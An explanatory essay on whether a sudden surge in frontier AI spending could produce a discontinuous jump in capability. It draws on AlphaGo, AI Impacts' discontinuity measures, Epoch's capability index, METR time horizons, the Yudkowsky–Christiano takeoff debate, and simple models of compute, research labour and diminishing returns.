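# Can a sudden rise in frontier AI spending cause a jump in capability?

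## What counts as a spending surge and what counts as a jump

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Companies make these models by running very large computations on specialised chips, and since 2023 they and their suppliers have steeply increased their spending on data centres. Some people want governments to go further and fund a national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work as well as a person. It is an open question whether spending on this scale can make the models jump ahead of their past trend or mostly keeps that trend going.

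A spending surge is spending growth well above its earlier rate. The earlier rate matters because AI budgets were already growing. If a budget has doubled every year for five years, the capability trend over that period already reflects annual doublings, so another doubling gives no reason to expect the trend to change. If the budget had been growing by 10% a year, a doubling would be a surge.

### AlphaGo and the neglected domain

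The hope or fear that money can produce a jump in capability owes much to the board game Go. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reported that AlphaGo also won 99.8% of its games against other programs, and called the victory over Fan a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away". Go programs had improved slowly until then. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that they took about thirty years to go from beginner to superhuman play, ending in 2017.

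DeepMind also put an unusual amount of staff and hardware into AlphaGo. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) reports that DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two on its own Go program. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run neural networks fastest). Brundage found no rival that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, although Facebook's program used 64 GPUs. On a single GPU and 48 ordinary processors, AlphaGo would have been only slightly stronger than the best existing programs, if at all. Extra hardware alone took it from roughly amateur to professional strength.

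The trend line that AlphaGo broke compared programs running on very different hardware. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* lists this among the weaknesses of its data. At one event in November 2014 the programs ran on two-core laptops, and eleven months later AlphaGo played its match on 1,202 processors. Brundage concludes that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the trend in reported performance, but may not have been ahead of a trend adjusted for people, data and hardware. He also points to Hiroshi Yamashita's 2011 forecast, which extrapolated the existing trend to predict superhuman Go in four years and was off by about one year.

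Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI will advance abruptly, draws a different lesson from the case. In an exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he argues that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go despite containing very little innovation relative to earlier AI technology, so techniques can improve smoothly without results doing the same. But if most of the techniques were old, the size of the effort becomes a more plausible explanation for the break. It can't be the whole explanation, since DeepMind's own tests showed that the new components made the program stronger.

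Go before 2015 was a neglected domain, a problem that had drawn little money and few skilled people. When a well-funded team takes up such a problem, it can use methods and hardware that already exist elsewhere to make gains in a short time that ordinary attention would have produced years earlier. Fifty times the usual number of processors was a modest expense for Google when the usual number was 36, but a fiftyfold increase might be impossible at any price for frontier AI, which already buys advanced chips in bulk. However, a particular method of training or running models can still be underfunded, even inside a rich company. A jump like AlphaGo's could therefore happen in one part of frontier AI even if it cannot happen in the field as a whole.

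### Jump, steepening and smooth progress

To say that a result came early, one needs a date on which it was due. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, supplies the usual definition. A discontinuity, according to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, occurs when a particular advance pushes some measure of progress substantially above what an extrapolation of the past would give. Its size is the number of years of past progress that the same improvement would have needed. As a formula:

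years ahead of trend = (new value − last value) ÷ past progress per year − years elapsed

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that has been rising by two units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in five years. At the earlier rate, that rise would have taken 100 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

Suppose an index has risen by 10 points a year for a decade and stands at 100 when a spending surge begins. Three things might happen next.

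| Years after the surge | Smooth progress | Jump | Steepening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 140 | 120 |
| 2 | 120 | 150 | 140 |
| 3 | 130 | 160 | 160 |
| 5 | 150 | 180 | 200 |

Under smooth progress, the index gains 10 points in the first year, which is one year's worth, and the lead over trend is zero. This doesn't prove that the money had no effect, because progress might have slowed without it. In a jump, the index gains 40 points at once, which is four years' progress in one year and creates a lead of three years. The old pace then resumes and the lead stays at three. In a steepening, the pace doubles, but no single year brings a dramatic change. The lead is one year after the first year and five years after the fifth, and it keeps growing for as long as the new pace holds.

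In the third year, the index is at 160 in both the jump and the steepening. Anyone who checked it only at the start and in that year could not tell the two apart, although they imply very different values for the fourth and tenth years.

When progress is unusually fast for two measurements in a row, AI Impacts generally treats the faster pace as a new trend, so a sustained acceleration soon stops counting as a series of small discontinuities. It also records no discontinuity when a measure only catches up with its trend, for example by standing still for a century and then making all the expected progress at once. This rule is useful for AI, where a long gap between two releases can make the later one look like a leap.

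Technologies sometimes jump ahead of trend and then keep improving at a faster rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) reports that the 1956 record flight of the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, was 19 years ahead of trend, and that average growth in the airspeed record then rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour per year. A superconductor (a material that carries current without resistance) discovered in 1987 worked at a temperature 140 years ahead of trend, and much faster progress followed. Famous advances don't always qualify as jumps. AlexNet, the neural network whose success in a 2012 image-recognition contest did much to start the deep learning boom, was less than ten years ahead of trend, though only two years of earlier contest results were available to define that trend.

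Measuring a jump always involves judging what the past trend was. For computer chess, one AI Impacts page reports a discontinuity of a bit over five years in 2007, while AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports one of four years in 2008, though both use the same Swedish list of ratings. Such estimates are accurate to within a year or two at best.

### From money to capability

Most large AI spending begins as capital expenditure (capex), which is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and power equipment. Much of it comes from the hyperscalers, the companies that build and run very large data centres, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computation from such companies, so the firm that reports the spending may not be the one whose model gains the capability.

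Capex buys chips, which have three uses once they are in service. Some serve customers, some run experiments and development work (R&D compute), and the rest carry out the final training runs that produce released models. Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary steps of computer arithmetic. AI Impacts similarly distinguishes between searching for a design, training a system and running it.

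A bigger final training run produces a stronger model with known methods. R&D compute works less directly, by helping researchers find better methods. This is algorithmic progress, which lets the same amount of computation produce a more capable model. Chips that serve customers do little for the next model, except bring in revenue that pays for later chips.

A surge in spending can produce a much smaller increase in the number of chips available for research and training. Suppose a company has bought 100,000 chips a year for three years and has 300,000 in service. Buying at the same rate would give it 400,000 a year later. Doubling its purchases would give it 500,000, a quarter more. Suppose also that half of the 400,000 would have served customers, and that rising demand absorbs 80,000 of the extra 100,000. Research and training then get 220,000 chips instead of 200,000, a gain of one tenth.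 Newer chips are faster, which would raise the gain, but a rush of orders can push up prices, which would lower it. If the company keeps buying at the higher rate, the gain grows gradually each year.

Every step between spending and capability takes time. A data centre needs a site, a building and a power connection before any chip can run in it, and chip makers fill large orders over months. Researchers need time to run experiments and learn from them. The final training run takes weeks or months, and testing comes before release. A sudden rise in spending therefore affects models gradually, and would most likely appear on a capability chart as a bend rather than a jump, even if the total effect is large. These delays also make it misleading to compare one year's capex with the same year's models. The delay is much shorter when a company moves chips it already owns from one use to another,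 so a jump is more plausible after a change of priorities than after a building programme.

### Two yardsticks and their scales

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from the research institute Epoch AI and gives each model a single score, combined from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The formula behind it, as set out by Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, is:

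benchmark score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, a model two units above it scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. Two models that score 88% and 27% on that benchmark are therefore three units apart. Epoch fits all the values of C, D and α together, using roughly 50 benchmarks and 200 models. Most of the models have results on only a minority of the benchmarks.

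The size of a point on the index is a convention. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version and scores 150 now. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at exactly 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at exactly 150, with no margin of error for either. This suggests that these two models anchor the scale and that one point is a twentieth of the distance between them. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162.5, give or take about three points. At the recent frontier pace of 14 points a year, three points is a little under three months of progress, so a lead over trend of a few weeks would be too small to detect.

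The threshold AI Impacts uses is also too high for this subject. AI Impacts notes discontinuities equal to ten or more years of progress, which is sensible for bridges and ships, where records go back centuries. At 14 points a year, ten years of progress is 140 points, but the gap between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 is only 36. A jump equal to one or two years of progress would already be a major event in AI.

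The time horizon comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR establishes how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the models on the same tasks, and fits a curve. In Lewis's notation:

chance of success = σ(α × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs and h is the model's horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR usually plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal multiples and the natural unit is a doubling. Lewis estimates that a model with twice the horizon completes about six percentage points more of METR's tasks.

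Lewis's main point is that the two formulas are nearly the same, with log h in place of C, and that the ECI chart shows a straight line while the time horizon chart shows an explosion largely because their axes differ. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, has one of 719 minutes. That step is larger in minutes than all the progress from zero to Opus 4.5, and Lewis finds it hard to believe that ability grew that much. The same step is only about 1.3 doublings, whereas going from a one-minute horizon to Opus 4.5 took more than eight. On the ECI, the step is five points. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, so steady gains in ability would show up as exponential gains in minutes.

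Whether a rise counts as a jump can depend on the choice of axis. If horizons were 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes in successive years and then 32 minutes the next year, the last step would be two doublings, or two years' progress in one year, which is a lead of one year. On a linear trend in minutes, the earlier pace was 7 minutes over three years, so the 24-minute step would be more than ten years' progress, a lead of more than nine years. Even a horizon of 16 minutes, exactly on the doubling trend, would appear more than two years ahead of the linear one. AI Impacts had the same problem with the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, which it put around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, whose growth rate itself keeps rising.

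A straight line on the ECI likewise depends on using a logistic curve. Other S-shaped curves fit the benchmark results equally well and would space the models differently, though Lewis grants that the broad picture would hardly change. He worries more that people design new benchmarks to suit current models. If the new benchmarks cover a narrower or wider range of ability than the old ones, they could hide a slowdown or an acceleration. The fitting procedure can correct for this only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape, which he doubts.

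This objection has less force against a comparison of dates. On Epoch AI's list, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 150.85 in April 2026. Stretching the scale doesn't change the order of the models, so the lag is still eight months. A lead over a trend line is more vulnerable to the objection, because someone has to choose a scale on which the trend is straight before extending it.

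## The arguments for smooth progress in a crowded field, and against

The best-known dispute about smooth and sudden AI progress dates from September 2021, before ChatGPT and the steep rise in data-centre spending. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had argued in a 2018 essay called "Takeoff Speeds" that AI would transform the world gradually. Yudkowsky disagreed, and the two discussed the essay in a long written chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, joined them when they resumed a few days later (Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, 2021). They mainly argued about Christiano's prediction that world output would double over four years before it ever doubled in one. Each man's position depends partly on how he thinks investment affects the rate of progress, so the dispute bears directly on spending surges.

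### The case for smoothness

Christiano argues that if a cheap change would make a product much better, and many companies are trying to improve that product, one of them has probably made the change already. The remaining improvements are harder and come in smaller steps. Somebody also usually builds a slightly worse version of a valuable product before a very good one, because the worse version is easier to build and almost as profitable. Christiano's essay, which he and Yudkowsky discuss passage by passage, applies this even to an extreme case. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, six months earlier it was worth somebody's while to raise half as much, train a weaker one and collect six months of enormous profits.

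Individual projects can still jump in capability. Yudkowsky gave the example of a system that works only once somebody tells its builders about batch normalisation, a technique that helps neural networks train reliably. Christiano replied that this happens all the time, but not to the best systems in the world, whose builders have already found such fixes.

Christiano also expected the money to arrive well before AGI did. In 2021 he put annual R&D spending at roughly $10 billion for AI and $100 billion for computer hardware, and he thought the total would reach trillions. He could be right that neglected things are easier to improve but wrong that nothing important will be neglected. He was only moderately confident in the whole picture. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an outside summary of the debate, he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

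AlphaGo fits Christiano's account because Go had attracted so little investment, but the jump that neglect has to explain is bigger than he first thought. He initially put it at a few years of progress. In a conversation with colleagues the following week, he estimated it in Elo points, a rating scale on which the gap between two players gives their chances of winning. A later DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself was rated about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. That amounts to sixteen years of progress in about five, which put the program eleven years ahead of the earlier trend. Christiano reduced this to about ten years to account for extra hardware and for ratings that exaggerate the gaps between programs trained on their own games.

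AI Impacts bases its argument for smooth progress on history. Jumps equal to more than about ten years of past progress seem to be rare in technology generally, so anyone who expects one from AI needs a reason to think AI is different. AI Impacts reviewed the proposed reasons and found none convincing, though it regards the question as open.

The base rate is rather imprecise. AI Impacts had verified about five large jumps when it made the argument, but its search was unfinished, and calculating a rate also requires the number of advances examined. The count excludes smaller jumps. It also excludes measures that start at zero when a new kind of thing first appears, which is where Yudkowsky would look for jumps. AI Impacts replies that an important new ability would also shift some older and broader measure, such as how well people can turn resources into profit. This is reasonable for abilities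 that people can sell straight away, but less so for a laboratory prototype.

### Yudkowsky's case for jumps

Yudkowsky thinks Christiano's argument confuses what goes into a system with what comes out of it. He argues that a precursor may contain nineteen of the twenty critical insights and still have far less than a tenth of the effect. One of his comparisons, in Yudkowsky and Christiano, is to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces an average of 0.999 neutrons in the next round, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 rounds. If each produces 1.001, a fifth of one percent more, the million grows to about 22 billion. Yudkowsky expects something similar when an AI becomes just good enough at improving itself for the improvements to compound.

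Yudkowsky's most frequent example is the step from chimpanzees to humans. The two species have nearly the same brain design, but humans have a space programme and chimpanzees have nothing close to one. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to a species that dominates the planet.

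Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for success at living as chimpanzees, not for science or technology, so a small change that would have made them much better engineers could go unused for millions of years. The summary compares this to a company that never set up a sales department. Its sales shoot up when it finally opens one, but only because management ignored something obvious for years, and AI companies have strong reason not to do that. Yudkowsky accepts that engineers aim at usefulness and evolution did not, but he says the human case still proves that small design changes with very wide effects exist, and that nothing forces companies to find weaker versions first. That seems right, but it shows only that a jump is possible. The chimpanzee comparison is weak evidence about how fast a well-funded industry will advance, and the summary also ends up giving it little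 weight.

Yudkowsky objects to the competition argument itself because he thinks investors explore possible ideas much less thoroughly than Christiano assumes. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's notion of a secret, meaning something that people could find out but few yet know. If the path to AGI is a secret in this sense, somebody could spend $1 billion on it before anyone else has spent $100 million, however much the rest of the industry is spending on other things. He adds that even heavily traded markets swing late and sharply. Shares related to Evergrande, a failing Chinese property company, were doing so the week he made the argument, weeks after he had read about its troubles. If traders can be so slow to respond to known problems, it's hard to see why research managers would reliably find every promising approach to AI.

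### Smoothness found afterwards

Yudkowsky also argues that people find smooth trends only in hindsight, once they know which measure to plot. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Somebody publishes a minor paper about improvement on a benchmark in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200. The growth rate is constant, but nobody at the time is plotting the measure that would show it.

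Neither man had much evidence to settle this. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky asked whether adding transformers, the neural network design behind modern language models, to graphs of performance against model size would make the lines jump. Christiano thought not. He said that transformers helped significantly, but that the gain was not huge compared with the gain from continuing to build bigger models, and that they arrived before people had started testing models on the tasks where transformers help most. He had only one such graph in mind and admitted that he was partly guessing what others would show. But if nobody was measuring those tasks, there was no earlier trend for transformers to break, so the absence of a visible jump is little evidence that progress was smooth.

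Yudkowsky and Christiano had a similar disagreement over GPT-3, the 2020 language model that did much more than its predecessor GPT-2. Yudkowsky doubted that any metric captured the difference people felt between the two models. Christiano answered, in the conversation with Cotra, that GPT-3 was a lot of progress but that a hundredfold increase in spending is also large, and that GPT-3 was roughly what the extra money should have bought.

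Christiano fairly objected that if the world is full of jumps, Yudkowsky should be able to predict where some of them are likely, or at least put higher odds on them than Christiano does. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, including benchmarks, revenues and investment. Yudkowsky was mostly reluctant, because his firm beliefs were about what happens once AI is powerful enough to improve itself. He was happy to extrapolate straight lines until then, but allowed that any of them might break, which made his view very hard to refute before that point.

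### Where a field ends

An objection in the comments under the exchange is harder for Christiano to answer. His theory depends on how crowded a field is, which changes with where one draws the field's boundary. Few people were trying to build heavier-than-air machines when the Wright brothers started work, so that field was neglected, but balloons and airships had been around for a long time and flight as a whole was fairly crowded. Startups raise the same difficulty. If a small company beats a large one and a defender of the theory says that nobody else was working on that exact problem, the defender would also have to explain why the field is that problem and not software in general.

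The theory that progress is smooth in crowded fields predicts nothing if its defenders can redraw a field's boundary after every jump, because they can always pick a narrower area that few people were working on. If a small team built AGI next year with a method no one had heard of, they could say that the theory still held because few people were working on that method, even though AI as a whole was crowded. Yudkowsky had made much the same point about AlphaGo. Companies were investing billions in better software at the time, but no other team of 15 people with access to a large company's chips was building anything like AlphaGo.

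Christiano replied, in effect, that a field should be defined by what people want, whatever method they use to get it. If something is obviously valuable, many people will try to get it in different ways, and all of those attempts count as one field. He said he would be surprised if an obscure method suddenly overtook the best existing way of doing something people care about a lot, even something as broad as making money. He accepted that this sometimes happens, but said it accounts for a minority of progress, and that startups making rapid and unpredictable technical advances account for a very small share. He added that the story about an unheard-of method could be told equally well about solar panels, rockets or semiconductors, and that their histories would be full of jumps if it were often true.

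He pointed out in Christiano and colleagues that the Wright brothers' aeroplane had to become much better before it was important. Aviation became an industry as the aeroplane improved, and the early machine's limited usefulness was closely tied to why so few people had been working on it. New methods usually start out worse than the ones they replace. In a small field, nobody pays attention until the new method takes the lead, but in a large one, investors notice and put in serious money well before then. An observer can therefore track the old and new methods as two smooth curves and estimate when they will cross.

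Christiano's critic in the comments partly agreed, and suggested that a new idea tends to show up first as a change in the trend's slope. If so, Christiano may be right that there are no jumps, and long extrapolations may still fail because each important idea steepens the trend.

The reply works better for the general pattern than for a particular case. In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about EfficientZero, a program that had reportedly learned to play Atari video games from only 100,000 frames. Yudkowsky thought the result, if true, refuted Christiano, because DeepMind had put substantial effort into the same part of AI. Christiano asked whether anyone had optimised DeepMind's earlier program, MuZero, for learning from so little play. Many people worked on game-playing AI, but very few may have worked on learning games from so little experience. The two men hadn't agreed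 beforehand which of these counted as the field, so the result couldn't settle their disagreement.

Researchers could test Christiano's theory by measuring how neglected a method of training or running AI models is before anyone knows the result. They would record the method's share of R&D compute and research staff, and name the capability it is supposed to improve. If a company's total R&D compute stays fixed, a method with 1% of it can grow fiftyfold by taking half the total, while a method with 40% can grow at most two and a half times. The theory would gain support if jumps came mostly from methods with small shares, and lose support if they came just as often from methods with large shares. A small share isn't enough to show neglect, because some methods get few resources because they don't work. Researchers would also want experiments at several scales to show that more spending on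 the method brings better results. Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate for such a test.

AI Impacts would take the prospect of a jump around AGI more seriously if recent AI progress included a substantial jump on a measure that people had already been working to improve.

Christiano did once identify a neglected area in advance. He wrote in the comments that automated theorem-proving had received little investment, so its computing budget could rise by several orders of magnitude and many easy gains probably remained. Even so, he initially gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by the end of 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores.

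The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by a factor of at least four. Christiano had said large gains were available in this area, so he seems to have misjudged the size of the gain more than where it would occur. But the models wrote their proofs in ordinary language and came out of well-funded work on general-purpose AI, so it is debatable whether theorem-proving was the relevant field.

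### When a large budget suddenly multiplies

Smooth progress in a crowded field depends on past spending being large compared with what anyone can spend now. Suddenly multiplying the budget removes that condition, as Christiano acknowledged. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he said their views would move closer together if R&D spending went from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. All past spending would then be a tenth of the new budget, so the field would look neglected by comparison.

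Ordinary growth, even when very fast, falls far short of Christiano's example, which requires one year's spending to be ten times the total for all earlier years. If spending has grown for many years at a constant annual rate g, each year's spending equals g times the total for all earlier years. At 10% growth, a year's spending is a tenth of the previous total. If spending doubles every year, it equals the previous total, and if it triples, it is twice that total. In a field whose budget had been doubling every year, the last year would account for about $50 billion of the first $100 billion, so spending would have to rise twentyfold in one year to reach $1 trillion.

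He didn't say exactly what this would do to a capability trend. He came closest in Christiano and colleagues, where he said a large and accelerating rise in human investment near the end could shorten the time AI takes to double its output. He imagined work on self-improving AI going from a few individuals to Google spending $10 billion within a few years. This would make the trend steeper, although a severe steepening could be hard to distinguish from a jump. He also expected investment to grow until the supply of skilled people became the main limit, and he thought companies would bid up the prices of other inputs. Under those conditions, ten times the money would buy much less than ten times the research.

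The argument from AI Impacts has a similar gap. AI Impacts reasons that if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using a great deal of it, so a jump would require the opportunity to appear suddenly. It knew of no particular reason to expect that, but a government or a group of investors could create such an opportunity by multiplying the budget overnight.

Yudkowsky said his model allowed for a late surge in spending but did not depend on one. He thinks important inventions often come from outside the mainstream of a large field, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did when far more money was going into other ways of travelling. A surge in spending on the most popular approach could therefore miss the one that matters. A surge would have a much larger effect if somebody had already found the right method and needed only money to scale it up. In one of his scenarios,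 an exciting result persuades a company's board to spend $100 million on scaling a single system.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also guessed at the effect of extra hardware in a chat (Christiano and colleagues). Yudkowsky said that twice as much might bring events forward by about three months, while Christiano thought a doubling was equivalent to about a year of software progress. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, which comes to ten months on Yudkowsky's figure and more than three years on Christiano's. These were offhand remarks, and a tenfold budget doesn't buy ten times the hardware at once. Still, Christiano's view gives more reason than Yudkowsky's to expect a sudden rise in spending to put AI well ahead of trend, even though Christiano argues for smooth progress.

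## Models of what a sudden rise in spending buys

Yudkowsky and Christiano guessed at the value of extra hardware, but a rough calculation is now possible because there are estimates of how fast training compute grows and algorithms improve. The result depends mainly on whether the extra compute goes to a larger final training run, which brings its gain all at once, or to R&D, where the effect builds up over time.

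### A larger final training run

Suppose the training compute of the best models normally grows by a factor g each year, and a surge lets one developer use s times the normal amount. The developer's lead is the time the trend would have needed to grow by the same factor:

years ahead of trend = ln(s) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Normal growth multiplies training compute by g^t in t years, and the formula gives the t at which g^t equals s.

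*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites growth in training compute of four to five times a year since 2010. If g is 5, ten times the normal compute puts a developer ln 10 ÷ ln 5 = 1.43 years ahead of the trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's measurements, cites growth of three to four times a year, which would make the lead 1.7 to 2.1 years. A surge gives a shorter lead when compute normally grows faster, because the trend catches up sooner.

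This calculation leaves out better algorithms. A common estimate is that algorithmic progress cuts the training compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. Together with fivefold annual growth in compute, that makes the trend equivalent to a fifteenfold increase in compute each year. Ten times the compute then equals ln(10) ÷ ln(15), or 0.85, years of the trend. A doubling equals about three months of the trend, which is what Yudkowsky guessed. It equals about seven and a half months of algorithmic progress alone, compared with Christiano's guess of a year.

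An estimate using the ECI is similar. Cunningham and colleagues find that a model's score rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.72-fold, so a tenfold increase adds about 15 points. That is a little over a year of progress at the recent frontier pace of 14 points a year.

The gain is small for the money because models improve with scale according to a power law. Roughly, the part of a language model's prediction error that more training can remove follows this rule:

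error ∝ compute^(−b)

If b is 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, ten times the compute lowers the error by 11%, and lowering it by another 11% takes another tenfold increase. A developer that moves from a $100 million training run to a $1 billion run gains a lead of about ten months, and would need a $10 billion run to gain ten more. AlphaGo used fifty times as many processors as its rivals, and a fiftyfold increase in compute would give a lead of 1.4 years. A lead of ten years, the size of jump that AI Impacts looks for, would take more than 500 billion times the normal compute.

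The developer also has to keep its spending above trend to stay ahead. If it makes one run ten times larger than normal and then stays at that size, normal growth in compute catches up in 1.43 years.

The lead could grow if more compute also leads to better algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that it does, and derive that growth in METR's time horizon must be proportional to growth in compute. Their paper is about slowdowns, but the same reasoning applies to a surge. A developer with ten times the normal compute for both training and experiments would eventually have better algorithms too, and its lead would rise from 0.85 years towards 1.43 years.

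### More compute for research

Final training runs use only a small part of a developer's R&D budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that they took 10% of the computation OpenAI spent on developing models in 2024, while experiments took the other 90%. The effect of a surge therefore depends heavily on what extra experiments achieve. A simple model of this is:

pace of progress = productivity × (research compute)^ε

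The exponent ε is usually below one, so each extra chip adds less to the pace than the one before. Gan (2026) sets it at one half in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, so four times the compute doubles the pace and ten times raises it 3.2-fold.

Gan uses this formula to study competition between AI companies during a future period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In his baseline, the period lasts 18 months. If a company halves the share of its compute that goes to research, the period lengthens only to 22.1 months, because total compute doubles every six months and the slower company has more of it by the time it reaches the later stages. Ten times the compute from the start would more than triple the pace at any given level of capability, but it would shorten the period only to about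 eight months, because some of the extra compute would soon have arrived anyway.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, includes researchers in his version, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also uses:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Ten times the compute with the same researchers raises the pace about 2.8-fold. Ten times the labour with the same compute raises it 3.5-fold, and ten times both raises it tenfold. A company can multiply its chips much more easily than its supply of good researchers, so a sudden rise in spending would probably raise the pace closer to 2.8-fold than tenfold.

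If software progress becomes 2.8 times as fast and growth in training compute stays the same, models improve 1.74 times as fast overall. This is because algorithms account for only about 40% of the fifteenfold yearly trend, measured in logarithms, and growth in training compute accounts for the rest. The developer would be 0.74 years ahead of the previous trend after one year and 1.47 years ahead after two, so capability would rise faster but wouldn't jump.

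The steepening lasts only if improvements stay as easy to find as before. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calculation that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. If improvements had become no harder to find, the added research should have made algorithmic progress accelerate. Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth, which Cunningham and colleagues build on, allows for each discovery making the next one harder to find. In a simple version that matches their figures, once algorithms are three times as efficient, improving them by another 1% takes three times as much research. In that version, ten times the R&D compute eventually makes algorithms 2.8 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, and progress returns to its earlier pace.

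The table compares the resulting leads, in years, for a developer that keeps ten times the normal level of compute as that level grows.

| Use of the extra compute | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Research, if improvements stay equally hard to find | 0.74 | 1.47 | 2.21 |
| Research, if each improvement makes the next one harder | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

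The third case seems closer to the historical record. In it, the developer ends up less than five months ahead, although the record is better evidence for the final size of that lead than for how quickly the developer gains it.

A company can also enlarge its final run without spending more. If it raised the run's share of R&D compute from 10% to 50%, the run would be five times larger, which is worth about seven months of progress. The share left for experiments would fall from 90% to 50%, which would slow research by about a quarter under either research formula. The formulas probably overstate the net benefit of this shift, and companies have not made it. Companies may need the experiments to avoid wasting a very expensive run, and larger models also cost more to serve to customers.

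### Sequence, duplication and prices

Some research has to happen in sequence, because the result of one experiment determines which experiment to run next. Greenblatt and the AI forecaster Eli Lifland make this point in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* by imagining a laboratory with the same total compute as a real one but much less time and fewer researchers. They argue that anyone who expects this laboratory to make much less progress should also expect researchers who think much faster than people to make much more. A spending surge gives a company more chips but no more time. If waiting takes up a quarter of each research cycle and money makes everything else ten times faster, the whole cycle becomes only about three times faster, and no amount of money can make it more than four times faster.

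Researchers working in parallel also repeat each other's work. Suppose ten teams each pick one of ten promising ideas at random. On average, they will test six or seven different ideas. Adding ten more teams raises the number to just under nine. Managers can prevent some duplication inside a company, but rival companies keep their results secret.

Compute may also become less useful when there are too few researchers to decide what to do with it. Greenblatt's formula has no upper limit, so the pace can always rise if the company buys enough chips. Economists often use a more general formula that allows for a limit. With equal weights and both inputs starting at 1, it is:

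pace = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula turns into a product like Greenblatt's, with both exponents at one half. When ρ is below zero, the scarcer input limits how fast progress can become. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that unlimited labour with fixed compute could make progress about six times faster if ρ is −0.4, but only twice as fast if ρ is −1. The formula treats the two inputs alike, so the same limits apply to unlimited compute with a fixed staff. At −0.4, ten times the compute makes progress 2.4 times faster and a hundred times the compute makes it 3.9 times faster, compared with 3.2 and 10 times faster under the product form with equal exponents.

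The evidence on ρ is inconclusive. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily research compute and labour replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, compute and labour were substitutes. In a version that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they were complements, meaning that each needs the other. A surge in chip buying would have very different effects in these two cases.

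Higher prices reduce the effect further. Cunningham and colleagues calculate growth in real research effort by subtracting growth in input prices from growth in R&D spending. If a rush of orders doubled the price of chips, ten times the money would buy five times as many chips. The lead from a larger training run would fall from 0.85 to 0.59 years, and the research speedup under Greenblatt's formula from 2.8-fold to 2.1-fold.

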